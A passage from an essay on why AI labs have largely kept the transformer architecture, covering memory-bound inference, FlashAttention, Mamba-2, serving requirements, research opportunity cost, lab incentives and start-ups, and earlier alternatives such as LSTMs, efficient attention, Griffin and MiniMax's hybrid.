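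This doesn't help with the KV cache, because each user has a different text. Even if eight query heads share each stored key, the intensity of reading the cache is about 8, which is far too low. Memory speed therefore limits the transformer too when texts are long. For each new token, an H100 would need about 1.2 milliseconds to read Jamba's 4-gigabyte cache and 9.6 milliseconds to read the comparable transformer's 32 gigabytes.

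In 2024 the chip start-up Etched argued in *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI* that memory speed was not the main limit in practice. Its example combined a 2,048-token prompt from one user with one new token for each of 127 others, which took 304 trillion operations and moved about 212 gigabytes, or more than 1,400 operations per byte. The calculation suits long prompts with short answers, but a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers has the opposite balance. The argument that transformers fit the chips well is therefore strong for training and much weaker for long answers, where most replacements for attention promise the largest savings.

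### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is the best-known account of how tools can decide which ideas succeed. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying matrices. Progress came after people repurposed GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A paper published a year later reported solving the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

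Hooker was writing about neural networks in general and conceded that her claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware. The term "hardware lottery" also covers both fit and lock-in, since a winning idea may fit today's chips only because earlier investment produced chips that suit it.

Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, described how software adds to the problem. They had worked on capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images. Programs for AI chips get most of their speed from kernels, finely tuned routines for particular operations, and nobody had written kernels for some of the operations capsule networks needed. Tools that generate kernels automatically were unreliable. In one test on an ordinary image operation, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search.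 The best workaround was to assemble the new operation from existing kernels, but this moved about a hundred times as much data as necessary, which Barham and Isard called a "performance cliff". Because few people write kernels for an idea without users, a new idea tends to stay slow and attract few users.

However, capsule networks may have lost out on merit. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) compared them with ordinary image networks in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* and found that they lacked the extra robustness people had credited them with. Popularity can also distort such comparisons, because a fashionable class of models gets more tuning, which improves its results (*The Benchmark Lottery*, 2021). A fair test of lock-in would have to put as much work into the rival architecture as into the established one.

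### FlashAttention

Programmers have also improved how well the transformer fits the chips. The standard method of computing attention writes a table with one score for each pair of tokens to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values. For n tokens and 16-bit numbers, this moves about 8n² bytes per head. The two matrix multiplications take about 4n²d operations, where d is the length of a key, so the intensity is about d/2 operations per byte. With a typical d of 128, that is 64, far below the 295 needed to keep an H100 busy. The chip therefore spends much of its time waiting for memory, even though attention consists mainly of matrix multiplications.

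FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never writes the table to main memory. It works as follows:

1. Load a block of queries and a block of keys and values into the small, fast memory on the chip.
2. Compute the scores for this block and turn them into provisional weights.
3. Add the weighted values to a running total, and keep track of the largest score and the sum of the weights.
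4. Load the next block of keys and values. If it contains a larger score, rescale the running total to match.
5. After the last block, divide the total by the sum of the weights.

FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, apart from rounding. According to *What Actually Works*, an essay on why some designs reached production, it made attention two to four times as fast and cut its memory use by a factor of about 10 to 20 on long texts. Rivals that saved memory by approximating attention became much less attractive, since labs could now get a similar saving without losing accuracy. The number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length, so FlashAttention only raised the length at which a design that needs fewer operations becomes worthwhile.

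Programmers did this work for attention early because so many people used it, which supports the lock-in explanation. But they could use the same technique for other designs. The first Mamba, which Dao co-designed with Albert Gu, also kept its state in the chip's fast memory.

### How Mamba became mostly matrix multiplication

The first Mamba still updated its state outside the chip's matrix circuits. A method called a parallel scan lets the chip combine many updates at once, but *What Actually Works* describes this as a worse match for GPUs than the transformer's matrix multiplications. In 2024 Dao and Gu redesigned the model as Mamba-2.

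In the notation of attention, and leaving out some details, the state is a matrix S. For each token t, the model updates the state and reads an output y from it:

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Here q, k and v play the roles of query, key and value, and aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older information fade. For the third token, writing out the updates gives

y₃ = a₂a₃(q₃·k₁)v₁ + a₃(q₃·k₂)v₂ + (q₃·k₃)v₃

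Mamba-2's state update is equivalent to attention without the softmax, with each token's score reduced according to how much the state has faded since that token. The model can therefore compute the same output either by updating a state or by multiplying matrices, as attention does. Mamba-2 splits the text into chunks of, say, 256 tokens, multiplies matrices within each chunk and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. Because the chunks have a fixed length, the total computation still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

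The chunked method does more operations than the plain recurrence, but it can finish sooner because an H100 does 16-bit matrix operations about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Dao and Gu reported that the core of the Mamba-2 layer ran two to eight times as fast as that of the first Mamba, which also made a much larger state practical. In exchange, they gave up some flexibility, because Mamba-2 uses one fade rate for a head's whole state, while the first Mamba could let different entries fade at different rates.

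Mamba-2 is good evidence that an architecture's speed depends on how well it fits the chip. Skilled programmers had already written special software for the first Mamba, and they gained another large speed-up by changing the design itself to suit the chip. Like Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Moonshot's linear attention work in chunks, which suits the chip. But pure state-space models still haven't reached the frontier, so slow training can't have been their only problem.

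### What a new design needs before a lab can serve it

A new architecture needs more than a fast training kernel, because a lab must also serve the model to millions of users. *What Actually Works* estimates that grouped-query attention took about 12 months to spread, FlashAttention 24 and mixture of experts 36, and attributes the differences to how much software each required. These estimates are a rough guide at best, because there is only one example of each kind. MiniMax named immature infrastructure among its reasons for returning to full attention.

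A recurrent state is harder to store in fewer bits than a transformer's cache. A transformer rounds each key and value once, when it writes them to the cache. A recurrent model rewrites its state at every token and may round it thousands of times. In a common 8-bit format, adding less than about 3% to a number has no effect, because the result rounds back to the old value. New information could be lost if the state is stored in that format. Engineers can use a larger format for the state, but this gives up part of the memory saving.

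Prefix caching saves work when requests start with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. If two requests share their first 9,000 tokens, a transformer's server can reuse the KV cache for exactly those tokens. With a recurrent model, the server can't recover the state at token 9,000 from the state at token 10,000, so it must have saved a copy at token 9,000 or earlier. Frequent copies take up a lot of memory. In one head, a state of 128 by 128 numbers holds as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens, if each key and value has 128 numbers.

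Speculative decoding is similarly difficult with recurrent models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one. If the large model rejects the third token, a server running a transformer deletes the cache entries from that token onward. A recurrent model's state already includes the rejected tokens, so the server must either keep a copy of the state from before each drafted token or redo the updates. In 2024, Etched listed speculative decoding among the features that alternatives to the transformer don't easily support.

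Large models also run on many chips, and each new kind of layer needs its own plan for dividing the work. Attention heads are easy to spread across chips because they work independently. The first Mamba needed more communication between chips than attention did, and Dao and Gu rearranged the layer in Mamba-2 partly to reduce this. Recurrent models have an advantage when engineers divide a long text among chips, since a chip can pass on a small state instead of all the keys and values.

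A new architecture must also work with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the training software makes the better ones more likely. Labs usually use one program to generate answers and another to train the model, and these two must assign nearly the same probability to each token. A recurrent model may update its state token by token when it writes and in chunks when it trains, so the rounding differs. If the two programs differed by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer would differ by a factor of 2.7. Real errors partly cancel out, but engineers still have to check them for every new design.

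These requirements are the best evidence for lock-in, because most of them come from software built around the KV cache. But they all have workable solutions, and companies that offer hybrids must have found ones good enough for their own products. Most of the work also only has to be done once.

### A chip that could run only transformers

Lock-in would be much stronger if labs filled their data centres with chips that could run only transformers. Etched set out to build such a chip, called Sohu. In a 2024 post, the company estimated that only about 3% of an H100's transistors multiply matrices, because most of the chip's area is used to make it programmable. Etched planned to remove most of that flexibility and said one eight-chip Sohu server would replace 160 H100s. It acknowledged that if state-space models or another new architecture replaced the transformer, "our chips will be useless".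 But Etched expected chips like Sohu to make that unlikely, since a rival would have to run faster on GPUs than the transformer did on Sohu.

Etched has since abandoned the restriction. Its *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes systems for "frontier models" in general. AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip*, a copy of the company's press release, lists Mamba among the models these systems already run. Deutscher's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026) reports that the company switched to chips for a variety of architectures. Its first customer, the investment firm Jane Street, installed a rack in July 2026.

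The company that had bet most openly on the transformer lasting now sells a more flexible chip. It didn't explain the change in its announcements. One plausible reason is that popular open models such as Qwen 3.5 are now hybrids, so a chip that couldn't run them would have had a smaller market.

### Whether new chips will favour other designs

Hooker wrote that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and that it makes commercial sense only if its use lasts more than three years. Chip makers therefore tend to design for models that have already succeeded. Although they bring out new generations every year or two, later chips may not suit a design that fits today's chips badly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* describes Rubin in the context of the move to mixture of experts, which labs had already made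 on older chips. A replacement for attention would probably also have to be shown to work on hardware designed for other models.

Nvidia's chip redesigns have so far increased the speed advantage of matrix multiplication. On the H100, 16-bit matrix operations are about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit operations, and on Rubin they are about 31 times as fast. This favours the transformer and also rivals like Mamba-2, whose computation is mostly matrix multiplication.

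Labs can try to influence the design of future chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, partly to create a market for it. Etched says it made design decisions with leading AI companies, but doesn't name them. Google is a better test of whether lock-in is the main obstacle, because it designs both its TPU chips and its Gemini models. If it were, Google should have been among the first to leave the transformer, but Google says Gemini 2.5 was still one. This suggests that the transformer's fit with the hardware or the quality of the model matters more, although Google didn't disclose which type of attention Gemini 2.5 uses and has years of transformer software to protect.

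Designing chips and models together could even strengthen lock-in. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this may commit the field to whatever is convenient now, and gives text diffusion as an example of a design that might suffer. That example is doubtful, because a diffusion model works on many positions at once and so reuses each weight more often than an ordinary model serving the same number of users, which suits current chips.

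Designs with a small state have a better chance on chips with very fast memory. The Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia sells for use alongside Rubin, has about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory and reads it at about 80 trillion bytes a second, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*. This memory is about four times as fast as Rubin's main memory but has less than a five-hundredth of the capacity. The 32-gigabyte cache of the transformer in the Jamba comparison would fill 64 of these chips, while Jamba's cache would fill eight. But operators can combine LPUs with Rubin chips, and Nvidia's projections for the pairing use models with KV caches of up to 400,000 tokens. If those projections hold, fast-memory chips will make long texts cheaper to process with transformers too.

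## What a new architecture is worth to a lab

Developing a new architecture takes researchers and compute that a lab could use to improve its model in other ways, such as better training data, small changes to the transformer, more reinforcement learning or a larger model. The value of the best alternative is the new architecture's opportunity cost. Even a design that scales predictably and suits current chips may be a poor investment if one of these alternatives would improve the model more.

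### Better data or better models

In small experiments, improvements in data have helped more than improvements in model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose model recipes and public datasets to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the optimizer, starting weights and training settings as well as the architecture. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which contains web pages linked by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

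Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the best split of compute between model size and amount of text. Losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score as an older one.

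At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the whole period (1.51 a year), and the better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). The two gains seemed largely independent, because adding a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the reductions in compute don't multiply. Changing both together cut compute by a factor of about 15 over six years (1.57 a year), while the product of 12.0 and 3.7 is about 44.

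Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because they think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. Larger runs are more likely to break down, run out of memory or become too slow to finish. Mixture of experts, sparse attention, better normalisation and FlashAttention all let runs get larger before these problems appear, but a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to have them. If the 2019 recipe broke down at 10²⁵ FLOP, no amount of extra compute would let it catch up, and an efficiency ratio couldn't measure the difference.

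Several other features of the experiment favour data over architecture. Small models have little capacity, so clean text helps them more than it helps large ones. Frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and strict filtering would leave them too little. All the test runs used texts of 2,048 tokens, which is too short to show much benefit from more efficient attention. The experiment also left out the cost of serving a model, so it didn't count grouped-query attention's smaller KV cache as a benefit.

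The results are also noisy. GPT-NeoX, a later recipe, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget, and a dataset called the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars. Quite different data might have done better on coding tests. The experiment leaves out reinforcement learning, which they credit with much of the past two years' progress.

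None of the listed model changes replaces attention, so the 3.7-fold gain reflects swapped components and better training settings. It is not evidence of how much a hybrid or recurrent model would have helped.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar figure from published results. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimated that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, had improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 10, or about 30% a year. He attributed a factor of about 3 to mixture of experts, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues had examined, and 2 to techniques they had left out. Multiplied together, these factors give about 9.

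As a check, Byrnes looked at the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. He suggested that this 600-fold drop might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from software optimisation and 8 from data. He picked these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model, and he raised his main estimate from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected. He put techniques for long texts in a separate category because he could not quantify them. His estimate, like Patel and Han's, therefore leaves out the main advantage of most replacements for attention.

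People inside the labs may see larger gains. Byrnes quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, many by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2 and a few by 10. Amodei guessed that together they amounted to about a fourfold gain a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice, for instance when engineers merely restore efficiency that was lost in moving to a larger cluster. Outsiders can't check, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that different assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

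### How good a long shot must be

The yearly rates allow a rough comparison. Suppose a team can spend a year on data and make the lab's compute go 1.51 times as far. Or it can spend the year on a new architecture, which has a probability q of making the compute go G times as far and otherwise brings nothing. If each doubling of efficiency is worth the same to the lab, the two projects are equally good when

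G = 1.51^(1/q)

The same formula with 1.24 compares the new architecture with a year of ordinary model improvements.

| Chance of success | Gain needed to match data work | Gain needed to match ordinary model work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 20% | 7.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 62 times | 8.6 times |

A design with a one-in-ten chance of success would therefore need a gain nearly as large as the 77-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer over the LSTM at 2017 budgets. A design that has already done well in medium-sized models may need only a twofold gain.

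The comparison overstates what one team could gain by working on data, because those yearly gains came from a whole field. A large lab also doesn't have to choose one project. The tenth team working on data will add less than the first, and Patel and Han note that filtering a fixed stock of web text can bring only limited gains. Opportunity cost is therefore a good reason to keep most researchers, but not all, off new architectures.

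### Waiting until scaling fails

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that labs will avoid the risk for as long as their present method works. He made the argument in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*:

1. New paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after an old one could no longer turn more scale into better results.
2. Large language models still turn scale into results.
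3. While they do, labs don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one.
4. If scaling hits a wall, labs will try the proposals they already have, and progress will resume after a few months of confusion.

Alexander uses "paradigm" to mean something broader than an architecture. His list of past breakthroughs includes chatbots and chain of thought as well as the transformer.

The second premise has the most support. A 2026 report in the AI publication Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. But labs have changed their data, training methods and model parts while adding compute, so their progress doesn't prove that compute alone would have been enough.

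The first premise fits the history less well. Researchers were still improving recurrent networks, though slowly, when the transformer replaced them. Larger pretraining runs were also still helping when labs added chain-of-thought training in 2024. Labs adopted both because the results were good, without waiting for the existing methods to stop improving.

The third premise is too strong if "pursuing" includes research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50%, according to the publication Transformer, so his lab has reason to look for them. The premise is more plausible for flagship models, but Moonshot replaced most of the full attention in Kimi K3 while ordinary transformers were still improving. Making long texts cheaper to process can justify a new architecture even if scaling keeps improving models.

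"A few months" is the most doubtful part. Alexander points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that labs already have the chips now. A lab would still need new kernels, settings and serving software, which took years to develop even for mixture of experts. AI agents may speed up this work, but a proposal tested only in small models may turn out not to work.

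Alexander estimates when the next big breakthrough will come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the transformer paradigm is nine years old, the chance that it survives another t years is 9/(9 + t). This gives a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The estimate is based only on the paradigm's age, and it predicts when a successor will be invented, which might be years before labs adopt it.

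### Paying first and copying later

A new architecture is worth less to a lab if rivals can copy it quickly. Even labs that publish nothing lose knowledge when people leave. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer announced his move from Google to OpenAI, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Nvidia also hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, who, like Shazeer, was one of the transformer's inventors. Outsiders don't know which ideas moved with them, but a researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any documents.

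Rivals can also copy an idea once they know it works. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. The following January, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained.

The value of a new design to a lab depends partly on how long rivals take to copy it. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it gives the lab an advantage worth $100 million a month until rivals copy it. If it fails, the lab loses a $500 million training run, so the expected loss is $250 million. If rivals need twelve months to copy the design, the expected gain is $600 million and the lab should try it. If they need three months, the expected gain is only $150 million and the lab should wait for somebody else to go first. Once rivals have copied the design, the lab would still have lower costs,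 but competition might force it to pass the savings on to customers.

The price of a failed run is realistic, though the evidence is second-hand. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on the transformer's possible successors, OpenAI spent at least $500 million on each major training run of Orion, a model it had planned as GPT-5 but released as GPT-4.5 after disappointing results. Outsiders have no evidence that Orion's architecture was unusual. A lab whose flagship model disappoints also loses months while rivals release better models, and for a leading lab that delay may hurt more than the lost money.

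A lab that is behind or short of chips has less to lose and more to gain from an efficient design. This may help explain why Chinese companies adopted hybrids early, though closed American labs may have done the same without saying so.

Labs also stay with the transformer because their staff already know how to work with it. Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, said in the podcast interview *I Invented the Transformer. Now I'm Replacing It* (2025) that researchers have already found architectures that work better. He argued that people in the industry won't switch to them unless they are "obviously crushingly better", because they know how to train transformers, understand their internals and have all the software ready.

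The transformer met that standard. Jones recalled that papers on recurrent networks used to report improvements from perhaps 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next letter. When his team tried deep transformers, they immediately got about 1.1, and colleagues came to their desks to suggest politely that they had miscalculated.

### The case against caution

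Choices that make sense for each lab may still be bad for the field. Jones worries that AI research is stuck in a "local minimum", a position that no small step can improve, even though a better one exists further away. The transformer made years of careful work on recurrent networks redundant, and he thinks today's small changes to the transformer may become redundant too.

In a talk reported in VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, the CTO said that record funding had narrowed research, because investors want returns and researchers fear that three or four other groups are working on the same idea. He suggested that someone who has just taken a job at a million dollars a year will feel pressure to prove their worth with a safe project. The transformer, by contrast, came from people who talked over lunch and had months to try things out.

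Jones has an interest in this argument, since Sakana AI works on alternatives. The lesson from recurrent networks is also less clear than he suggests, since some of that work survived. Gated DeltaNet's rules for fading old entries, for example, resemble the gates of an LSTM. But his proposal is modest. At an event in March 2026, described in MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), he said that transformers still had enormous value and recommended that companies give a small subset of their teams 5 to 10% freedom to do research without pressure. That is compatible with the calculation above, in which long shots deserve some effort but not most of it.

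Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made a related complaint in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He said scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the industry with more companies than ideas. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. More compute and data would reliably produce a better model, while research might produce nothing.

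Sutskever also disputes that testing an idea takes enormous compute. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he equates to about two current ones. Patel objects that people adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agrees. So a small group can discover a new architecture with little compute, but convincing a frontier lab to rely on it takes much more.

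His main concern is that models generalise much worse than people do. He hints at a remedy but won't describe it, because companies no longer discuss all their ideas freely. The remedy may be a new training method rather than a new architecture, so his criticism supports riskier research in general more than replacing the transformer.

### Bets on something new

Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Zeff's Wired report, *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, cited sources who said OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute with Tworek over research direction. In a podcast interview with Vance, Tworek said the large AI companies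 had become conservative as a whole. This is direct testimony from a senior insider, but he had lost the dispute and was about to start a competitor.

His company, Core Automation, wants to develop new learning algorithms and architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* also covers Flapping Airplanes, which is looking for designs that learn from far less data. The publication Transformer describes several other start-ups that doubt large language models are enough.

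| Start-up | Funding | What it wants to change |
|---|---|---|
| Core Automation (Jerry Tworek) | Seeking up to $500 million | Learning algorithms and architecture |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Architecture and training, perhaps without the usual way of adjusting weights |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Over $1 billion | Predicting abstract descriptions of the world instead of words or pixels |
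| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Over $1 billion | Learning from trial and error instead of human text |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | $1 billion | Simulating physical environments |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | $13.5 million | Combining language models with symbolic reasoning |

Only the first two clearly aim at a new architecture. The others mainly want to change what a model learns from or predicts, and they could do much of that with transformer layers. The five that have completed funding rounds raised at least $3.19 billion between them. Patel cited public estimates that a company like OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. If even a small share of that goes to new designs, the large labs may be spending as much on them as these start-ups are.

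OpenAI's appointment of Shazeer suggests that at least some of the money does. He announced the move without describing his new job, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer for ten years (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). The job title comes from a welcome message by Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, which appears in Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). Chen praised Shazeer's work on transformers, mixture of experts and efficient decoding, and that record would suit a search for better components. The publication Transformer nevertheless took the appointment as a sign that even Shazeer is starting to look beyond the architecture he helped invent.

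Shazeer's career also shows that a large company can let a start-up take the early risk, then pay to hire its people. He left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google brought him back in 2024 through a licensing deal that Huxiu puts at $2.7 billion. Character.AI's main attraction was its products and staff rather than a new architecture. A start-up that found a better architecture could expect similar offers, so investors have a reason to fund the search and labs have a reason to wait for the result.

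## Alternatives that were tried and dropped

Since 2017 researchers have tried many replacements for full attention, and a few reached the size of a commercial model. LSTMs and purely recurrent models were dropped because transformers beat them in tests that gave both the same data. Most efficient-attention designs from 2019 to 2021 never had a published large-scale test, and neither did Google DeepMind's Griffin. The best-documented case is MiniMax, which built a large hybrid of linear and full attention, went back to full attention for its next generation, and then switched to sparse attention.

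### LSTMs after 2017

Google Translate ran on LSTMs when "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer. On English-to-German translation, the smaller of the paper's two transformers scored 27.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Google's LSTM system scored 24.6 and needed about seven times as much training compute.

LSTMs lost mainly because they performed worse for the same amount of computation. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, they needed many times the compute. LSTMs also train slowly on GPUs, but that can't explain this result because the tests counted operations, not hours.

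Recurrent networks lasted longest where fast generation mattered. In 2020 Google Translate used a transformer to process the source sentence and a recurrent network to generate the translation, because the recurrent network was faster at generating text and most of the quality came from the transformer. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, has since worked with colleagues on xLSTM, a modernised version with up to 7 billion parameters, but nobody has published one at frontier size.

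### Efficient attention, 2019 to 2021

The next alternatives kept the transformer but were designed to reduce the computation attention needs. Reformer sorted queries and keys into buckets with a hash function that tends to group similar vectors, and each query attended only to its own bucket. Linformer condensed the keys and values of a whole text into a few hundred summary rows. Performer replaced softmax with random functions whose products approximate it, so the multiplications could be done in the same order as in linear attention, which takes less computation. In the papers that introduced them, all three performed nearly as well as full attention, mostly in tests on models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

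Alternatives to quadratic attention solved a problem that few people had yet. *MiniMax-01* (2025) gives the training compute of a transformer as proportional to 1 + n/(6d), leaving out a negligible term, where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the width of the vectors. The second term is the part of attention that grows quadratically with length. GPT-3 read 2,048 tokens at a width of 12,288, so this part added only 2.8%, and OpenAI had little to gain from removing it. At MiniMax's width of 6,144 and a length of a million tokens, the quadratic part takes 27 times as much compute as everything else.

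FlashAttention then removed another reason to accept an approximation of attention. Linformer's summary rows also mix earlier and later tokens, which works for a model that processes a whole text at once but not for one that generates text token by token.

Tay and colleagues independently tested Performer at larger sizes, and it did badly. Reformer had no comparable test. Its central idea, that each query should attend only to the keys most relevant to it, later returned in a form better suited to GPUs.

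### Recurrent models and exact recall

Purely recurrent language models had a revival in 2023. RWKV, a community project led by Bo Peng, reached 14 billion parameters. RetNet, from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, reached 6.7 billion, and the first Mamba reached 2.8 billion. In their inventors' tests, all three did about as well as transformers of similar size on standard benchmarks, and Mamba matched some transformers twice its size.

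Their weakness is exact recall, and simple arithmetic shows why. A basic linear-attention head stores the past as a sum, S = k₁v₁ᵀ + … + kₙvₙᵀ. To retrieve the value that belongs to key kᵢ, the model multiplies the state by a query equal to that key. If every key has length 1, the result is

Sᵀkᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼ·kᵢ)vⱼ

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from everything else in the state. The interference is guaranteed to vanish only if all the keys are at right angles to each other, which is possible for at most 128 keys of 128 numbers each. With random keys and unrelated values, the squared dot product of two keys averages 1/128. Measured by squared size, the interference is then as strong as the answer at 129 entries and about eight times as strong at 1,000. Rules for fading and overwriting old entries free up space in the state but don't enlarge it.

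A real model has many heads, which adds storage but still leaves a linear layer with far less than full attention on long texts. Each linear layer in MiniMax's first large hybrid has 64 heads, each with a state of 128 by 128 numbers. The layer therefore stores about a million numbers, as many as one of the model's full-attention layers caches for 512 tokens. For a text of a million tokens, the linear layer has about one two-thousandth of the full-attention layer's storage.

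A recurrent model can do better if the question comes before the text, because it can then keep the information needed to answer it. Full attention doesn't need the question first, because it can look back at the whole text. *MiniMax-01* compares full attention to going through a book again for every new token.

MiniMax trained models with up to 7 billion parameters that used only linear attention. They performed comparably to transformers on most tasks, but worse on a test of retrieving one fact hidden in a long text. MiniMax concluded that pure linear attention was unsuitable for large language models.

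Nvidia researchers reached a similar result in 2024 with 8-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Their pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tests but fell behind on those that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released a pure Mamba model with 7 billion parameters that year, then moved to hybrids in 2025.

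Pure recurrent models were therefore dropped because of a weakness in the architecture, which better chips or software wouldn't fix. The same evidence supports using recurrent layers as one component of a model.

### Griffin and RecurrentGemma

Google DeepMind's Griffin (2024) has two recurrent layers for each layer of local attention, which reads only the latest 1,024 tokens. Google DeepMind trained versions with up to 14 billion parameters. Griffin matched Meta's Llama 2 on average after training on less than a sixth as many tokens, though differences in the data may explain part of that. Google then released open-weight versions called RecurrentGemma, first with 2 billion parameters and later with 9 billion. The smaller one performed about as well as Google's transformer of similar size, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens to RecurrentGemma's 2 trillion.

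Google's next open models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, had attention in every layer. The company hasn't said why. Hardware is an unlikely explanation, because Griffin's developers had written a special kernel for Google's TPU chips and reported that the architecture trained about as efficiently as a transformer.

Poor recall is a more plausible reason that Google dropped Griffin. When asked to look up a number in a phone book, Griffin was perfect only up to the length of its attention window. It has no layer that can attend to the whole text. Gemma 3 also uses local attention to save compute, but some of its layers can attend to the whole text. Adding a few such layers to Griffin might have solved the problem, but Google never published a large model of that kind. We can't tell from the public record whether Google rejected Griffin after a fair comparison or just gave other work priority.

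### MiniMax's hybrid

MiniMax took linear attention further than anyone had before. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model, released in January 2025, has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion of them per token. Of its 80 layers, 70 use Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention that processes text in blocks, and the other ten use full attention.

According to the formulas in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), Lightning Attention updates its state the same way as Mamba-2, except that each head fades old entries at a fixed rate. If a head multiplies its state by 0.99 at each step, an entry retains 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000, however important it was. Mamba-2 can adjust the rate to the incoming token.

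MiniMax tested the idea before committing to it. It trained transformers, pure linear models and hybrids at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law to each:

| Design | Fitted loss |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 3.7087·C^−0.0798 |
| Lightning Attention only | 3.5391·C^−0.0768 |
| Hybrid | 3.4797·C^−0.0763 |

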